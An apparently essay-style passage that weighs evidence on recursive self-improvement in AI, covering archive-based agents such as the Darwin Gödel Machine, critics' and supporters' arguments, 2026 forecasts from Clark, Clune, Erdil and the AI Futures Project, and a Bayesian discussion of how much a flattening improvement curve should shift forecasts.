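Yang's point about judgement fits the archive evidence much better. Nearly all of these systems depend on benchmarks with ready-made tests. ELITE did not need them, but it mostly fixed faults that a model could detect in the code. When interviewed, Yang was about to join OpenAI and had no obvious reason to play down the technology.

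In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2026) argues that forecasters rely too much on tests that a computer can mark. Companies now train models specifically to produce answers that a program can verify. Rapid progress on such tests therefore doesn't show that models are getting better at the other things self-improvement requires.

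Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Copies of the same model have too little variety, so they converge on the same ideas. An archive is partly a response to this problem, and the DGM lost nearly all of its gain without one. But an archive can only preserve variety among scaffolds, so every agent in it may still share the base model's blind spots.

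The best evidence in Salvaggio's article comes from an experiment in the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and interpret the results, and the papers' authors then graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering, but they didn't make good use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

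Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, present the experiment as an early result of their own research programme and say that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Salvaggio therefore relies on the same evidence here as they do.

The experiment exposes a weakness that archive runs can hide. When an edit fails, the DGM can go back to another parent, but it needs a benchmark score to detect the failure. In open-ended research, someone has to notice the failure without such a score.

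Other sceptics offer less support for their views. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Matthew Barnett of the AI company Mechanize on "data and compute bottlenecks" and the business professor Ethan Mollick, who sees some marketing in Anthropic's account of its productivity. Barnett's short remark represents one side of the dispute over computing power but does little to settle it.

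### Direction and level

Supporters reply that critics should judge an early technology by where it is heading, not by its current level. Jeff Clune, a senior author of both DGM papers, told Schlak that AI-generated images were poor before 2016 and astonishingly realistic a few years later. Clune thinks self-improving AI is now where image generation was a decade ago, and that all the remaining obstacles have solutions that need refinement.

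In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark supports a similar argument with figures from a test in which a model has to speed up a small program that trains a language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Clark adds that many of today's strong benchmark results started out weak and improved dramatically within about a year.

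The comparison with image generators is a good answer to anyone who dismisses self-improving agents because the DGM only matched existing human-written software, but it is weak evidence for compounding. People improved image generators by designing better methods and training larger models, and the generators did not design their successors. Clark's figures likewise show new base models getting better at a task, but not how much each model helped to build the next.

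Supporters can also choose their analogies from the technologies that succeeded. Ren, Chen and colleagues, whose survey is otherwise favourable to self-improving agents, describe a less encouraging case, Douglas Lenat's 1980s program EURISKO. It could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems, but its success depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues say that modern agents still have the same difficulty evaluating their own changes reliably.

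The DGM and DGM-H automate more of the improvement loop than ADAS did, but nobody has shown that the loop is getting faster.

Even optimists admit that today's models have serious gaps. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine, expects AI to overcome its present barriers. But according to Schlak, he thinks the true leap will come only when robots can operate machines and build more of their own kind. Better scaffolds alone wouldn't give robots those abilities.

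### What the forecasters rely on

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In November 2026, it sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define it roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

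METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's two central estimates are that progress is running at 2 times its old speed and would run at 1.2 times without AI, which gives a similar ratio of 1.67. Even in the most aggressive forecast Lifland's group made in August, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

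The group then estimated an arrival date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date when those futures must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

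All of this depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. If AI's share were 44%, the rough figure from the earlier discussion of experimental computing power, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

Clark's forecast came several months before METR's assessment and relies on public benchmarks. Clark gives a better than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Clark argues mainly that AI research is mostly patient engineering, which AI already does very well. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it could automate its own development without them, though more slowly.

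In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both consider the gap between their forecasts fairly small and think society needs a plan for either outcome.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. AI might find new drugs faster, for example, while clinical trials continue to take years. This argument is mainly about what happens after AI improves, so it can be true even if AI research accelerates. They also have doubts about recursive self-improvement itself, because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with clear answers and on open-ended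 ones.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Spring 2026 | AI able to build its successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Public benchmarks |
| Clune, interviewed by Schlak | July 2026 | Self-improving AI | About 10% within two years, 50% within five | Knowledge of the field |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
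| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | November 2026 | AI better than any expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | – |

None of these forecasters cites archive-based agents as a reason for their dates. The methods Lifland and colleagues list start from laboratory data, employees' estimates or growth models. Clark's benchmarks test new base models, and Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment that tests research skill. The differences Patel singles out between Erdil and Kokotajlo don't involve archive runs either.

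Clune helped build the best-known archive systems, yet put the chance at 10% within two years, much lower than the figures from forecasters who rely on other evidence. The comparison is loose, because the forecasts cover different events and Clune's came before METR's assessment. Clune also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that raised more than $650 million, and so had little commercial reason to give such a cautious figure.

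### How earlier forecasts turned out

The DGM's plateau at 50% on SWE-bench Verified was clearly a limit of one model, one search and one budget, not of coding agents in general. Clark reports that the best score on the benchmark rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview, though memorized fixes may account for some of that rise.

Clark also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a research paper's results from its code. The best score on its hardest tasks was about 21.5% in September 2024. By December 2025, a newer model had reached 95.5%.

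The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake, expecting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%.

Their forecasts have also moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made little further change in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's assessment then suggested that the speedup from AI, which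 the group had revised down in December, was already large.

These records are a reason to distrust any forecast that treats a plateau as permanent. They don't show that self-modification caused the faster progress, because new models, more computing power and human research all contributed.

### How far a flattening curve should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that recursive self-improvement is feasible, then sees an archive run whose gains come early and shrink. Bayes' rule gives the update:

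new odds = old odds × P(result if feasible) / P(result if not feasible)

Suppose the forecaster gives such a curve a probability of 0.8 if recursive self-improvement is feasible and 0.9 if it isn't. Both figures are high because a bare starting agent has easy faults to fix and the score has a maximum. The old odds are 1, so the new odds are 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and the curve lowers the forecast only from 50% to 47%.

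Five such curves would lower it to 36% if they were independent. They are far from independent because many of the runs share benchmarks, simple starting agents and ideas about how to search, so the real change should be much smaller.

Other results would be more informative because their probabilities differ more between the two cases. All the figures below are invented.

| Result | Probability if feasible | Probability if not | A 50% forecast becomes | A 20% forecast becomes |
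|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains come early and then shrink | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% | 18% |
| Each later improver adds more to the same agent at equal cost | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 60% |
| Later improvers show no such pattern | 0.7 | 0.95 | 42% | 16% |
| Progress at a laboratory speeds up over three model generations, with no extra growth in computing power or staff | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 50% |

A positive result from saved improvers would change the forecast far more than a negative one. The improvers might fail to get better because their base model is frozen or because the experiment covers only scaffolds, so a failure would be weak evidence about a loop that also trains new models. If computing power and staff had grown no faster than before, a sustained speedup at a laboratory would be strong evidence, because it would be hard to explain without some kind of feedback.

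The AI Futures Project's method works on the same principle. Its August model gave less than a 4% chance of the speedup that the project later inferred from METR's assessment, so keeping only the simulated futures with a speedup that large removes more than 96% of them. Almost all would remain if the project instead kept those in which a coding agent's score rose early and then flattened.
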